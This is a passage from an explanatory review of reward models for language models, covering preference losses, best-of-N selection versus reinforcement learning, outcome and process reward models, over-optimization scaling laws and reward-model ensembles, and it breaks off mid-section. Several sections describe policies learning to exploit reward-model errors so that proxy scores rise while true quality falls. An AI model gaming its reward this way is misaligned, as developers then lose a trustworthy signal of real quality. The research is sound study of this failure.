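# Surveys of reward models for language models: what they cover, and whether they connect accuracy to the policies trained

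## Reward models, policies and how each is measured

A reward model is a learned model that scores a language model's output. The score stands in for a person's judgment or a check of correctness, and developers use it to pick the best of several outputs or to train the language model towards outputs that score well. The language model is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward. Researchers have published several surveys of reward models since 2024. To follow them, a reader needs to know how people build reward models and use their scores, and which of several different measurements they mean when they call a reward model good.

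Language models start out by learning to predict the next word of human-written text, which is only loosely related to writing good text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that this training treats important errors, such as invented facts, the same as unimportant ones, such as slightly wrong synonyms. The paper studies summaries of Reddit posts, where no simple formula captures what makes a summary good. ROUGE, the usual automatic measure, counts the overlap between a summary and a reference that a person wrote. It agreed with human labelers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from models trained only by imitation, and on about 50%, no better than chance, for summaries from models improved with human feedback. People can judge summaries, but too slowly to score every output the policy samples during reinforcement learning.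 So the team had people compare a limited set of summaries, which alone took thousands of hours, then trained a model to predict those judgments and used it to score everything else.

This recipe became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) breaks it into three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Reward models matter most where no fixed check exists. Where one does, such as a known answer to a maths problem or unit tests for a program, developers can use a verifiable reward instead.

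### From comparisons to a score

The training data consists of preference pairs, each with a prompt, two responses to it, and a label for which response is better. For example, the prompt might be a forum post and the responses two summaries of it, only one of which keeps the poster's question. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note that these relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Stiennon's team released 64,832 comparisons. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, had labelers rank between four and nine responses at once. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. Labels can also come from other language models instead of people, and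 Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe much work of this kind in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*.

To build the scorer, developers usually take a language model, remove the final layer that predicts the next word, and put in its place a small layer that outputs a single number, r. They then need a rule that connects two such numbers to a label. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that also serves to rank sports teams from their wins and losses. It turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B:

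P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the label the judge actually chose:

loss = −ln P(chosen over rejected)

If the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the difference is 1, the probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. If the judge had picked the other response, the same scores would have given that choice a probability of 0.27 and a loss of 1.31, and training would have pushed the scores together and eventually reversed their order. When the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. When the chosen response scores 3 points higher, the loss is only about 0.05, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin contribute little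 to further training.

Adding 10 to both scores makes them 12 and 11, but the difference is still 1, so the probability and the loss don't change. The same holds for any constant, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because the formula only compares responses to the same prompt. A score of 2 therefore means nothing by itself, and a response that scores 5 on one prompt is not necessarily better than one that scores 3 on another. Because adding a constant doesn't affect the loss, Ouyang and colleagues could shift the scores before reinforcement learning so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero.

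Doubling the scores from 2 and 1 to 4 and 2 keeps their order but raises the probability from 0.73 to 0.88. The size of the gap indicates how confident the model is, and only some uses of the score depend on it.

### Two uses of the score

The simpler use is best-of-N selection. The policy samples N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The policy's weights do not change. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which shares its main title with Lambert's book, describes this as using the reward model to rerank responses rather than as a training objective. Only the order of the scores matters, so scores of 2 and 1 select the same response as scores of 4 and 2, or 12 and 11.

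Reinforcement learning changes the weights. The policy writes responses to a set of training prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (for years the common choice was PPO, proximal policy optimization) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Left at that, the policy would drift towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The training objective is to maximize

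E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response that the policy π samples for it, E is the average over prompts and responses, and π₀ is the frozen starting model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is the average of ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. The number β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the starting model. In practice the algorithm applies the penalty to each response separately, so the reward for a response becomes r(x, y) − β · ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)). With β at 0.05, a response that is 10,000 times more probable than it was under the starting model has its reward reduced by about 0.46.

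Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from giving only one kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's outputs similar to the text the reward model was trained on, where there is reason to trust its scores. When training optimizes too strongly against the reward model, the score keeps rising while true quality falls, a failure called over-optimization.

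Adding a constant to every score for a prompt makes no difference here either, because it changes the average reward of every possible policy by the same amount and so leaves the best policy unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues state this in a short lemma. The gaps between scores do matter. The policy that exactly maximizes the objective gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). If β = 0.5 and two responses score 2 and 1, this policy multiplies the starting odds of the first over the second by exp(2), about 7. If the scores are doubled, it multiplies them by exp(4), about 55. Real training only approximates this policy, but two reward models that rank every response identically can still produce different policies, even though they make identical best-of-N selections.

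The two uses also differ in how far they can move the output. On the same KL measure, best-of-N drifts from the starting model by about ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 for N = 16 and reaches 5 only at around N = 400. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit. In an experiment that varied the strength of the penalty, Stiennon's team trained one policy that reached a KL of 250.

### Discriminative, generative and implicit reward models

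The scorer described so far, a language model with a layer that outputs a number directly, is a discriminative reward model. A generative reward model is a language model that gives its verdict as text, often after writing out its reasons, or as the probability of a verdict word such as "yes". Some generative models only pick the better of two responses, so the developer has to convert their verdicts into numbers. *EnGRICH* (2026), for instance, ranks a group of responses in a tournament and spaces the rewards evenly from 1 for the top rank to 0 for the bottom.

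An implicit reward model scores responses from the policy's probabilities relative to π₀'s, without a separate scorer. Rafailov's team rearranged the formula for the ideal policy to solve for the reward, and got β · ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) plus a term that is the same for every response to a prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, so developers can train the policy directly on preference pairs and calculate a reward from the probability ratio.

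Any of these can be either an outcome reward model, which gives one score to a complete solution, or a process reward model, which scores each step.

### Accuracy and policy quality

Pairwise accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response labelled better. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define it as the probability that the difference between two scores has the same sign as the difference in true reward, for pairs drawn from a stated distribution. Accuracy ignores the size of the difference, so a model that scores a pair 2 and 1 and a model that scores it 1.001 and 1 are equally accurate on that pair, although the second gives a policy almost nothing to learn from there unless someone rescales its scores. Accuracy also depends on which responses are compared. Benchmarks supply ready-made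 responses, often from a mix of other models, whereas in training the reward model scores only what the current policy writes. Razin and colleagues warn that benchmark accuracy can mislead when these two sets of responses differ substantially.

The accuracy to expect from a reward model depends on where the labels come from. The InstructGPT reward models predicted the preferences of the labelers they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time. The training labelers agreed with each other on only 72.6% of comparisons. Benchmarks built on verified answers leave more room for high scores, and some of them don't test pairs. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly asks the reward model to pick the one right response out of four, so guessing is right 25% of the time, compared with 50% for pairs. A model that won each single comparison 80%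 of the time would pick the right response only about 51% of the time, if the three comparisons were independent. Accuracies from different benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable.

Policy quality is how good the policy's outputs are after training, judged by something other than the reward model used in training. Training is meant to raise that reward model's score, so a higher score shows little more than that the optimizer worked. The early papers used human judges instead. Stiennon's team defined policy quality as the percentage of a policy's summaries that humans prefer to the reference summaries. Their policy with 1.3 billion parameters reached 61%, against 43% for a model ten times its size trained only by imitation. In the InstructGPT work, labelers preferred the largest trained model's outputs to those of the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons.

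Human judges are expensive, so later work often uses test questions with known answers, a strong language model as judge, or a "gold" reward model, usually a larger one, whose scores the researchers treat as the truth. The gold model is the least convincing of these because it is also a learned substitute with its own errors. Policy quality also can't be reduced to one number, since results differ by task. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, compares policies trained with reward models of different sizes. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with the 72-billion one raised accuracy on AIME25, a mathematics competition, by around 3% and changed scores on the coding benchmarks by less than 1%.

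### Three meanings of "downstream performance"

Papers that look beyond accuracy usually report "downstream performance", and the phrase covers three different results.

Reported policy performance often means best-of-N results. The section on policy performance in *When Distance Distracts* (2025) tests only best-of-N selection, with a gold reward model grading the selected responses over 1,000 prompts, and presents this as a close mirror of how RLHF uses a reward model. That seems to overstate the similarity. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) tested the same reward models with both best-of-N and PPO, using a small policy and a gold model as judge. Three of the baseline methods performed similarly in best-of-N, but under PPO two of them quickly degraded as the policy learned to exploit their errors.

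A reward model can also guide a search. It scores unfinished solutions, and a search procedure extends the promising ones and abandons the rest. As in best-of-N, the policy's weights stay fixed, but the reward model's scores have to be useful on partial solutions, which a test on complete responses does not measure. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) groups search with selection as guidance at test time and treats reinforcement learning as a separate application.

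Of the three, the quality of a policy after training takes the most resources to measure and is the easiest to measure badly, because many other things can vary between two training runs. *EnGRICH* provides an example of a clean comparison. Its four training runs share the same prompts, starting policy, optimization settings and generation budget and differ only in the reward model, and the evaluators are independent of all four reward models.

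These results can differ for the same set of reward models. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between scores on their benchmark and best-of-N results across 113 reward models, but a low correlation with the quality of policies after PPO, which they were able to test with only 17 reward models. *Nemotron-Cascade* likewise reports that a higher score on the original RewardBench, the most widely used benchmark of this kind, does not necessarily bring a better policy. A survey can therefore cite plenty of "downstream" evidence without showing whether a better score on a reward-model benchmark means a better policy, which is what a developer choosing a reward model for training most needs to know.

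## From final answers to reasoning steps: outcome and process reward models, 2021 to 2024

A program can check whether a solution to a maths problem ends in the right answer, so researchers could label training data for a mathematical reward model without asking people to compare responses. But a solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and starting in 2022, several groups scored each step instead of the whole solution. Some of them trained policies with these reward models, though the best-known study used its reward model only to choose among finished solutions.

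### Verifiers trained on final answers

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic. The GPT-3 models they worked with rarely recovered once a solution had gone wrong. They addressed this with a verifier, which researchers now usually call an outcome reward model (ORM). They fine-tuned a policy on the training problems, sampled 100 solutions to each, labelled every solution by whether its final answer was right, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict that label. At test time they sampled 100 solutions to each new problem and used the verifier to select one. With this method, a 6-billion-parameter policy slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter policy that answered once.

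The labels here are absolute, right or wrong, so there is no need for the Bradley-Terry formula. The ORM outputs a probability r that the solution is correct, and the usual loss is the cross-entropy, which Liu and colleagues give in their survey as the average over solutions of

loss(ORM) = −[y · ln r + (1 − y) · ln(1 − r)]

where y is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the ORM gives a solution 0.9, the loss is 0.11 when the answer is right and 2.30 when it is wrong. (Cobbe's team actually minimized the squared difference between r and y, and found that cross-entropy made a negligible difference.) Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, an ORM score is meant to be comparable between problems: 0.9 is an estimate that nine in ten such solutions are right.

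By default, the verifier made a prediction after every token (a word or word fragment), and every token in a solution had the same label. Halfway through a solution, the best possible prediction is therefore the share of solutions with the same beginning that reach the right answer. Cobbe's team called this a value function, a term from reinforcement learning. It is harder to learn than a single prediction at the end of the solution, but the token-level verifier overfitted less and eventually did better than the solution-level one. Dropout, a standard guard against overfitting, made the solution-level verifier perform similarly well.

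Selecting solutions with the 6-billion-parameter verifier gave better results up to about 400 samples per problem, then worse ones. The team attributed the decline to larger pools being more likely to contain wrong solutions that fool the verifier. This is over-optimization that occurs without training the policy. The team also knew that their labels counted some badly reasoned solutions as correct.

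### Human labels on each step

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, measured how often that happens. At DeepMind, using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, they tracked two error rates. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong final answer. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems in which human annotators found at least one wrong step. In one example, a policy had to count the face masks a man uses in two days. It multiplied his six masks a day by two, with the stated reason that there are "2 days in a day", and got the correct answer, 12.

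To train a process reward model, or PRM, the team asked annotators to mark the first major mistake in a solution. Every step before the mistake got the label 1, and the mistake and everything after it got 0. The PRM loss is the ORM loss summed over the K steps of a solution:

loss(PRM) = −Σ [yᵢ · ln rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) · ln(1 − rᵢ)], for i = 1 to K

Suppose a three-step solution goes wrong at the second step, so its labels are 1, 0, 0. If the PRM gives the steps 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, the losses are 0.11, 0.51 and 0.22, or 0.84 in total. Most of the correction goes to the second step, where the PRM's score was furthest from the label. An ORM would get only one label, marking the whole solution as wrong. After cleaning, the annotated data contained 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels. This is very little data, so the team started the PRM from the ORM's weights.

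The main results, all from choosing among 96 sampled solutions per problem, were as follows:

| How the policy was trained | How one solution was chosen | Final-answer error | Trace error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement on final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement on final answers only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
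| Imitation of human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement with the ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement with the PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Majority voting means taking the most common final answer among the samples. When the same method was used to choose among samples, a policy trained only on final answers got nearly as many answers right as one trained to imitate human solutions, but its reasoning was much worse. The ORM and the PRM hardly differ. The 0.9-point gap in trace error means little, because the ORM's 4.4% would be 0.6% if both annotators had to object to a step and 8.3% if only one did.

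Uesato's team found a plausible reason for the similarity. The ORM's predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels used to train it just 77% of the time. The team suspects that a model can recognize a bad step more easily than it can work out the answer internally, so an ORM learns to check steps. They warn that this may be true only in mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer.

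They also trained policies with each reward model through expert iteration, which samples many candidates, keeps those with the highest reward-model score, fine-tunes the policy to imitate them, and repeats. With the ORM they sampled 96 complete solutions and kept the best. With the PRM they sampled 96 versions of the next step, kept the best, and continued from it. The table doesn't isolate the effect on the policy, because the reward model also chose the final solution. Greedy decoding removes that choice, since the policy writes a single solution from its most probable tokens. The greedy final-answer error was 41.1% before reinforcement, 35.0% after reinforcement on final answers, 34.4% with the PRM and 31.2% with the ORM.

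So the ORM produced the better policy by about 3 points, although the two reward models were almost equal at selection. I take this as only an early sign that selection results don't carry over to training, because the two procedures also differed in what they sampled, and the team picked the best round of each run by its error after reward-model selection, not by its greedy error.

### PRM800K and selection among 1,860 solutions

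In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, first released in May 2023, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) repeated the comparison with a stronger base model (GPT-4 before any training on human feedback), far more human labels, and the harder problems of the MATH dataset. Labelers marked each step positive (correct and reasonable), negative, or neutral (ambiguous, such as a step that is technically valid but a poor idea). The resulting dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The team added 4,500 of MATH's test problems to the training data and kept 500 for testing. Later work often reuses those 500 under the name MATH500.

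Random solutions often contain obvious mistakes, and labeling those adds little, so the team mostly showed labelers solutions that the current PRM rated highly but whose final answer was wrong. The PRM must have scored at least one wrong step too highly in each. In a smaller experiment, they estimated that one label on a solution chosen this way was as useful as about 2.6 labels on random solutions. Supervision stopped at the first wrong step, so a PRM learns more than an ORM only from incorrect solutions, where it also learns which step went wrong first.

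The policy generated 1,860 solutions for each test problem. Selecting a solution with the process reward model (PRM) gave the right answer on 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model (ORM) and 69.6% for majority voting. The PRM's lead grew with the number of samples. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 samples per problem, the PRM scored 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. The ORM did worse than majority voting on the three Advanced Placement subjects (calculus, chemistry and physics).

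The ORM was trained on 100 random solutions per problem, a set about ten times larger than the PRM's training set, PRM800K, with no overlap between them. For a fairer test, Lightman's team trained three series of small reward models on identical solutions, using the large PRM in place of human labelers. The first series was trained on the PRM's step labels, the second on its labels for whole solutions, and the third on final-answer checks. When the models selected among 500 solutions, the series trained on step labels did best at every data size. The PRM's whole-solution labels also gave clearly better results than final-answer checks, because the PRM could reject a solution that reached the right answer by bad reasoning. Some of the ORM's deficit in the main result therefore probably comes from mislabelled solutions and would shrink with cleaner outcome labels.

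All of these figures come from using reward models to select among solutions. Lightman and colleagues kept the policy fixed rather than training it with the PRM. They called reinforcement learning a natural next step but deliberately left it out. Their 5.8-point advantage for process supervision is good evidence about choosing among solutions, but it does not show which reward model would train the better policy.

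### Sampled completions in place of human labels

Few groups could afford 800,000 human labels. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the labelers with a second language model, the completer, and a set of problems with known answers. Their procedure for labelling a step is:

1. Take a sampled solution and cut it off after the step.
2. Have the completer finish the solution N times from that point. The team used N = 8.
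3. Check each of the N final answers against the known answer.
4. Turn the number of right answers into a label for the step.

They tried two ways of scoring a step from its completions. The hard estimate is 1 if any completion reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise. The soft estimate is the share of completions that reach it. If 3 of 8 completions are right, the hard estimate is 1 and the soft estimate is 0.375. If all 8 are right, both estimates are 1.

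The hard estimate becomes more lenient as N grows. If the completer succeeds from a given step with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 0.1, that is 34% with 4 completions and 57% with 8. This fits the results on 160 GSM8K steps that Wang's team labelled by hand. Hard estimates agreed with the human labels 86% of the time at N = 4 and less often at larger N, while soft estimates moved closer to the human labels as N increased. PRMs trained on either kind selected solutions about equally well, and the team used hard estimates because a standard language-model training setup can handle them as two ordinary tokens.

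The 86% figure probably overstates the accuracy of the labels in the training data. It comes from a 70-billion-parameter completer on grade-school problems, while the completer used for the training data had 7 billion parameters and also had to handle MATH.

Even so, the PRM worked well for selection. Choosing among 256 solutions per problem from a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2 policy, it picked a correct solution for 44.5% of the MATH500 problems, against 40.4% for an ORM and 39.4% for a majority vote. On GSM8K the figures were 93.2%, 91.8% and 88.0%. It also beat a PRM trained on PRM800K, but that doesn't show that sampled labels are better than human ones. Wang and colleagues point out that their dataset was four times larger, and that PRM800K consists of GPT-4's solutions, which differ from those of the open models they tested.

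Wang's team then trained policies with the PRM, which Lightman's team had not done, using PPO with a reward at the end of each step. They measured policy quality by checking greedy-decoded answers against known ones. Mistral-7B rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. PPO with an ORM raised it to 81.8% and 31.3%. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2, the PRM's advantage over the ORM was 2.4 points on GSM8K and 0.8 on MATH. The PRM's gains over the ORM are modest but consistent, and in the opposite direction from Uesato's greedy results. It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the step labels, because the PRM runs also gave rewards more often. The comparison also lacks a PPO run rewarded directly by the answer check, an obvious alternative when every training problem has a known answer.

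The PRM was less useful for selecting solutions after the policy was trained with PPO. Before training, its choice among 256 Mistral solutions beat the majority vote on MATH500 by 37.3% to 35.1%. After training, it lost by 41.1% to 42.3%. The team attributes this to the original reward model no longer being good enough for the stronger policy. Similarly, a 7-billion-parameter reward model choosing among a 70-billion-parameter policy's solutions did worse than a majority vote. A PRM's selection score therefore depends heavily on which policy produced the solutions, and a score measured before a training run can be out of date by the end of it.

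Sampling is cheaper than human labelling but still expensive, since a ten-step solution needs 80 completions. Liu and colleagues describe OmegaPRM, a 2024 method that uses binary search to find the first error instead of testing every step. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* avoids step labels altogether.

 

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trains an implicit reward model on final-answer labels only. The log probability ratio for a whole solution is a sum over its tokens, so the part of the sum that belongs to a step can serve as that step's reward. The paper calculates that collecting data and training with Math-Shepherd's method takes about 38 times as much computation as the version of its own method that needs the least computation. That version did not beat a majority vote by itself, but using its scores to weight the votes did.

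### From step scores to a solution score

To choose among solutions, a developer has to turn the step scores of each into one number. The usual options are the product of the scores, the minimum, and the score of the last step. They can disagree, as in this invented example:

| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.90 six times | 0.53 | **0.90** | 0.90 |
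| B | 0.95, 0.65, 0.92 | **0.57** | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| C | 0.60, 0.80, 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.60 | **0.97** |

Different rules for combining a PRM's step scores can lead to different choices of solution. Lightman and colleagues use the product, which they interpret as the probability that every step is correct. The product penalizes longer solutions. A solution with twenty steps scored at 0.98 each gets 0.67, while one with five steps scored at 0.95 each gets 0.77. Wang and colleagues use the minimum because they consider a solution only as good as its weakest step. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) uses the last step's score. With that rule, a PRM beat an ORM built on the same PaLM 2 model, by a margin that grew with the number of samples.

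The appropriate rule depends on what the labels mean. Multiplying the scores is right if each one is the probability that its step is correct given that all earlier steps were. Uesato's labels mark whether all steps so far are correct, so the last score already covers the whole solution, and multiplying would count doubt about an early step again at every later step. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) compares the rules by how strongly the combined score correlates with a solution being correct. The minimum score had the strongest correlation overall, followed by the last step's score. Correlations were higher on GSM8K and MATH, the sources of the PRM's training problems, than on other datasets.

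### Correct steps and promising steps

PRM800K and Math-Shepherd both produce what researchers call process reward models, but their labels answer different questions. A PRM800K label records whether a person judged the step correct. A Math-Shepherd label estimates how likely the completer is to reach the right answer from there, which Liu and colleagues call the step's value:

V(s₁, …, sᵢ) = P(the final answer is right, given the problem and steps s₁ to sᵢ)

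The face-mask solution shows how a false step can have a high value. "2 days in a day" is nonsense, but it is followed by the number 12, so a completer continuing from there will probably answer 12. A correct step can also have a low value. Suppose the first step in solving a hard problem is correct, but the completer solves the problem from there only one time in ten. All eight completions will then fail 43% of the time, and the step will get a hard label of 0 because the completer is weak. Wang's team found that larger completers produced labels closer to human judgment, and that a completer not trained on the test questions did markedly worse.

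Human labels aren't purely about correctness either. Uesato's annotators had to mark a step as a major mistake if it was false or if nobody could reach the right solution without undoing it. Lightman's neutral label allowed for steps that are valid but unhelpful.

Math-Shepherd's soft estimate is close to what Cobbe's token-level verifier was learning in 2021. Cobbe's team had one sampled ending for each point in a solution, while Wang's had eight. The Math-Shepherd PRM's scores are therefore closer in meaning to those of a token-level ORM than to those of the PRM trained on PRM800K.

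Value is arguably the better target for selection and search, which aim to reach the right answer, while correctness is the better target for finding mistakes. ProcessBench and PRMBench, two benchmarks that appeared soon afterwards, test whether a PRM can find errors, so a PRM trained on value labels may score badly on them and still be good at picking solutions.

Value labels cause another difficulty in reinforcement learning. On an easy problem, the value is high from the start, so a policy rewarded with the value at every step collects most of the reward regardless of what it writes. Setlur and colleagues, whose work Liu's survey covers, instead reward the change in value. If completions succeed 3 times in 8 before a step and 6 times in 8 after it, the step receives 0.375, while a step that doesn't change the success rate receives nothing. BiRM and DuaShepherd use both kinds of label,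 and each has one output for whether the step is correct and another for its potential to lead to the right answer.

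## Over-optimization and reward-model ensembles, 2022 to 2024

When Cobbe's team let its verifier choose among more than about 400 solutions, the results got worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this kind of decline systematically for reward models trained on preferences. Human judgments would have cost too much at this scale, so they used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work as a "gold" model in place of human judges. They generated 100,000 pairs of responses, labelled the response with the higher gold score in each pair as the better one, and trained "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-N or PPO, and tracked the gold score during optimization.

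The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers according to a small proxy was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado. The proxy scored it much higher than "A sponge", but its gold score was −0.34.

Benchmarks of reward-model accuracy weren't yet common. The papers that followed continued to evaluate a reward model by optimizing against it and checking the results.

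### The fitted curves

Gao's team found that a simple formula fits the gold score for each method:

best-of-N: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · ln d)

R is the average gold score, shifted so that the starting policy scores 0. The distance d is the square root of KL(π ‖ π₀), the divergence between the optimized policy π and the starting policy π₀. The constants α and β come from fitting the curve to the data and differ between the two methods and from proxy to proxy. Roughly, α is how fast the gold score improves at first, and β is how strongly over-optimization lowers it.

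The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to a KL of 4 and an N of about 147. At N = 60,000, the KL is about 10 and the gold score has dropped to 0.66. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Its formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where the slope is infinite, but the alternatives the team tried fitted worse.

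The team settled on the best-of-N formula after seeing data only up to N = 1,000, and its predictions held when they extended the experiment to N = 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller β under both methods, and the change was smooth enough that the team could predict the peak gold score from proxy size. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The team found no equally clean rule for the amount of data, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still notes this gap. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

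If a proxy's score were the gold score plus independent, well-behaved noise, the noise would make selection less effective, but the gold score would keep rising. Because it falls instead, Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

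In these experiments, the KL penalty, the usual defence against over-optimization, kept the policy from drifting as far but did not improve the gold score at any given KL, so stopping the training early would have worked as well. The team cautions that this result may depend on the training settings.

Over-optimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, using GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well.

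The gold model also makes mistakes. When the proxy chose among 30,000 answers to the riddle, it picked one about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge answer. These curves don't show any mistakes that the gold model shares with the proxies.

### Three ways to combine scores

Gao's results suggest using a larger reward model, but that requires a larger pretrained language model to build it from. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, proposed a cheaper option, which is to fine-tune several copies of the same small model and combine their scores. If the copies make different mistakes, a response that fools one of them will probably not fool the rest. For k reward models with scores r₁ to rₖ, they compared three rules:

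- mean: R = (r₁ + … + rₖ) / k
- worst case: R = the lowest of r₁, …, rₖ
- uncertainty-weighted: R = mean − λ · variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the k scores from their mean, and λ sets how heavily disagreement counts against a response. The rules can pick different responses, as in this invented example with three reward models and λ = 0.5:

| Response | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Mean − 0.5 · variance |
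| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4, 4, 1 | **3.00** | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| B | 2, 2.5, 3 | 2.50 | **2.00** | **2.42** |

The mean selects A, and the other two rules select B. B is the better choice if the first two models overrate A and the third model's score reflects a real flaw. If the third model is wrong about A, the cautious rules reject the better response. The uncertainty-weighted rule lies between the other two, and it would also select A with λ below about 0.27.

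But the zero point of the scores is arbitrary, so the third model could just as well score both responses 2 points higher. A would then have 4, 4 and 3, and B would have 2, 2.5 and 5. The mean still selects A, but now the worst-case rule (3 to 2) and the uncertainty-weighted rule do too. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that the minimum and the median are therefore meaningless unless the models share a zero point. They added a small penalty to the training loss that pushes the two scores in each pair to sum to zero.

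### Ensembles against a gold model

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao's experiment with open models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold model 7 billion, and most of the proxies 44 million. Each ensemble had five members trained on identical data. Only their random seeds differed, which changed the order of the data and the starting weights of the scoring layer. The team also ran a version with 25% of the labels flipped to imitate disagreement among labelers.

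In best-of-N selection with up to 12,500 samples, all three rules beat the average single reward model. They raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 70 to 75% with noisy ones. These percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on where the gold score has its zero, so win rates are more informative. With noisy labels, the uncertainty-weighted ensemble's choice had a higher gold score than a single model's on about 58% of prompts. After PPO, the figure was 63%.

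Best-of-N showed no over-optimization with the two cautious rules. It did with the mean when the labels were noisy, probably because one member's large overestimate can still raise the average. The same seems to have happened in PPO. With noisy labels, the variance among members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only around 20% with the uncertainty penalty. The policy trained on the mean was evidently finding responses that some members overrated.

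Over-optimization was harder to prevent with PPO than with best-of-N. Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced it but didn't stop it. Adding a small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, stopped it without making the policy noticeably worse. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, and the policy ended up clearly worse. An ensemble of four reward models gave most of the benefit, and a fifth added little.

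The team also noticed that a single reward model's loss on held-out comparisons was a poor predictor of whether using it would lead to over-optimization. The ensemble member with the highest loss didn't lead to over-optimization in best-of-N sampling, while some with lower losses did. The differences in loss were small, but a developer choosing by held-out loss would have rejected the most robust model.

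### Errors that every member shares

Coste's team concluded that cautious ensembles are effective against over-optimization. Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human preference data for two of their three tasks, were less hopeful. They suspected that reward models built on the same pretrained model would make similar mistakes, so they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave them 25 reward models for each task and size.

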